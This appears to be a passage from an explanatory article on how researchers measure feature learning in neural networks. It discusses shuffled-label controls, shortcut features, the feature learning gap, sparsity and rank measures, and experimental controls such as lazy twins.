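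The researchers could tell that this was memorisation because the clouds became easier to separate when they grouped the mislabelled images by the labels used in training, but harder to separate when they grouped the same images by true class. The early layers barely changed and still grouped the images by true class. Before memorising the wrong labels, the network had classified many of these images correctly.

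Using the true labels doesn't guarantee a reliable measure. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much the pattern of active neurons reveals about an input's true class, out of a possible 2.639 bits. In a network with three layers of 25 neurons, the estimate was 2.535 bits after normal training and 2.433 bits after training on shuffled labels, although the second network classified only 15.9% of new examples correctly. Wide networks divide the input space into many small regions, and in this dataset nearby inputs tend to belong to the same class. The region an input falls into therefore reveals its class even if the network hasn't learned the classes. With five neurons per layer, shuffling lowered the estimate more, from 1.949 to 1.411 bits.

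### When the label is hidden in the image

Rich training can also hurt performance when all the training labels are correct. Nam and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST digits after replacing the first ten pixels of each image with a code for its label. The network could therefore learn to classify the training images from either the code or the digit. In the test images, the code was random, so only the digit was useful.

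When the researchers trained every layer, the network relied on the code and did poorly on the test images. It used only its ten strongest features, which were irrelevant to identifying the digits in those images. When they trained only the output layer, the network used all its features, relied on the whole image and did better. Choosing the network with the lower rank would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

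The test was deliberately designed to put rich training at a disadvantage. The code was perfectly reliable in the training images, so learning to read it was a reasonable solution, and the network would probably have done very well if the codes in the test images had been correct. The result shows that rich training can concentrate on a few predictive properties of the data, but not that those properties are usually the wrong ones.

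### The feature learning gap

Göring and colleagues measured feature quality with the feature learning gap, which is how far a trained network's test error falls below that of a kernel method using the network's initial features.

Some of their experiments used merged-staircase functions. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the target is a sum of products that can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new input, as in

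z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

A network can learn such a function in stages, because finding z₁ makes z₁z₂ easier to find. In the experiments, the target depended on eight of 30 inputs. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the network's test error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel method's. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had similar test errors up to about 10,000 examples. A near-zero gap between their errors may therefore just mean that the training set was too small.

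The researchers then asked whether measures of feature learning that don't use test data could replace the gap. A measure of quality should at least distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on shuffled labels, so they tested several kinds of measures for this ability.

One measure was the change in the neural tangent kernel, calculated as 1 − CKA between the kernels before and after training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it didn't distinguish true from shuffled labels. For fully connected networks on the staircase function, it rose at around 3,000 examples with true labels but not with shuffled ones. But when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared without a corresponding change in test error.

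Another measure was feature use, the number of eigenfunctions of the last layer's kernel needed to account for 95% of the network's output. It gave similar results for true and shuffled labels on both CIFAR-10 and the staircase function.

Both measures compare the network only with itself. A network has to change its features to memorise labels, and it uses those features to produce its outputs, so memorisation can look the same as useful learning. When Göring and colleagues replaced the network's output in the second measure with the correct target function, the result closely followed the test error. But that version requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those for new data can measure the test error directly.

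Feature dimensionality was a third candidate. Here a feature is a direction wᵢ in the hidden layer, and its dimensionality is

‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Three equally long directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, each score 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔, because they share two dimensions.

*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* contradicts itself about what feature dimensionality showed with 20,000 training examples. The text says that training on true labels produced a first layer with mostly near-zero values and a few larger ones, a pattern "absent entirely in shuffled data". A figure caption reports the reverse, with this pattern for shuffled labels and a diffuse distribution for true ones. The two passages may describe different layers, since the caption draws a conclusion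 about the final layer, but the paper doesn't say so. Its online listing shows only the original version of 25 July 2025, so no revision there settles the question. The paper's broader conclusion that feature dimensionality is not a conclusive measure of quality has other support, because the values also depend heavily on the scale of the output.

Calculating the gap requires labelled test data and a kernel matrix with an entry for every pair of training examples. The two methods also differ in more than their features. For example, the networks used weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, while the kernel method fits the training data by solving a system of equations. A positive gap is good evidence that training improved on the initial features, but better features may not account for all of it.

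### Is it fair to test these measures with shuffled labels?

Researchers who want to measure the strength of feature learning can object that the shuffled-label tests use the wrong criterion. A network that memorises 50,000 arbitrary labels may have changed its hidden layers a great deal, and a measure of strength should detect that. Nam and colleagues designed D to be independent of performance, and they present their shuffled-label results as evidence that a network's richness need not match its performance.

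This defence works well for D and kernel change but less well for sparsity and rank, because the rescaling and cats-and-dogs examples show that these are unreliable measures of strength too.

Networks trained on random labels can also learn something useful. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, 2020) trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images with real ones. The first stage sped up the second. Training tends to make the weights larger, which could by itself speed up later learning, but the benefit remained when the researchers scaled the weights back to their initial size between the stages.

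"What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?" traces part of the benefit of pre-training on random labels to the first layer. It proves that, for normally distributed inputs, random-label training aligns the principal components of that layer's weights with those of the data, and it reports the same alignment with real images. The network had learned the structure of the images, which shuffling the labels doesn't change.

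With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the first stage slowed the second. The later layers had become too specialised, which left more ReLUs inactive on the new task. Final test accuracy on real labels was lower in both cases, so faster training did not mean better features overall.

Feature learning can also be stronger without being better when the labels are correct. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the scale of the network's output and stopped training at a fixed training loss. The networks generalised best at an intermediate scale, and eventually did worse as the scale moved training further towards the rich regime.

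### Controls for a claim of feature learning

The first control is the same network with random weights, measured with the same formula on the same inputs. The finding that 2.7% of neurons are active in trained T5 is informative because about 50% are active in the untrained network. Several random initialisations are better than one because they show how much the measure varies by chance.

The second comparison is with a copy of the network trained on shuffled labels. If the copy's sparsity and rank fall as much as the original's, the fall isn't evidence that the original learned the classes. It's best to measure both networks on new inputs, since neural collapse can make them indistinguishable on the training set. Shuffled labels also take longer to fit, which gives weight decay more time to act and neurons more time to die. Comparing the networks after the same number of steps, as well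 as at the same training accuracy, helps to separate these effects from memorisation. Training another copy on random images can show how much of the change depends on the structure of real images.

The third control is a lazy twin, a copy of the network that fits the same data with little or no change in its hidden features. It shows whether the new features were needed. If the twin does equally well on new data, the original's lower rank can't be the reason for its good performance. Enlarging the output or shrinking the targets doesn't guarantee a lazy twin, as Nam and colleagues' runs with smaller targets showed. Freezing every layer except the output layer does guarantee one, but the frozen network is easier to outperform than a lazily trained one, which can still make small, useful changes in all its layers.

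The fourth control checks for rescaling by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing the rank. This removes the effect of scale, so in the example with four neurons the effective rank is 4 both before and after the neurons are rescaled. But a neuron that outputs almost nothing except noise then counts as much as any other. An alternative is to multiply each neuron's activations by the size of its outgoing weights. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its activations and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same, and neurons with small outgoing weights count for little.

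These four comparisons can rule out other explanations for a low value, but they can't show that the features cause the performance. That requires changing the features and measuring the effect, as the bottleneck test did for rank. Stephenson and colleagues took a network that had already memorised wrong labels and reset the weights of individual layers to their values from an earlier epoch. Resetting late layers could restore performance on new images, which is stronger evidence than the shrinking clouds alone that those layers were responsible for the lost performance.

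Li and colleagues set the sparsity of a vision transformer directly. Throughout training, they kept only the 128 largest of the 3,072 activations in each feedforward layer for each input and set the rest to zero. The table compares this model's ImageNet accuracy with that of an ordinary vision transformer.

| Condition | Ordinary | 128 largest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, normal images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
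| 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Random noise added to test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |

Forcing the network to be sparse made no difference under normal conditions, so greater sparsity does not by itself produce better features. It did help when 80% of the labels were random. The ordinary network then began to overfit after about 45,000 steps, while the sparse one kept improving until the end of training.
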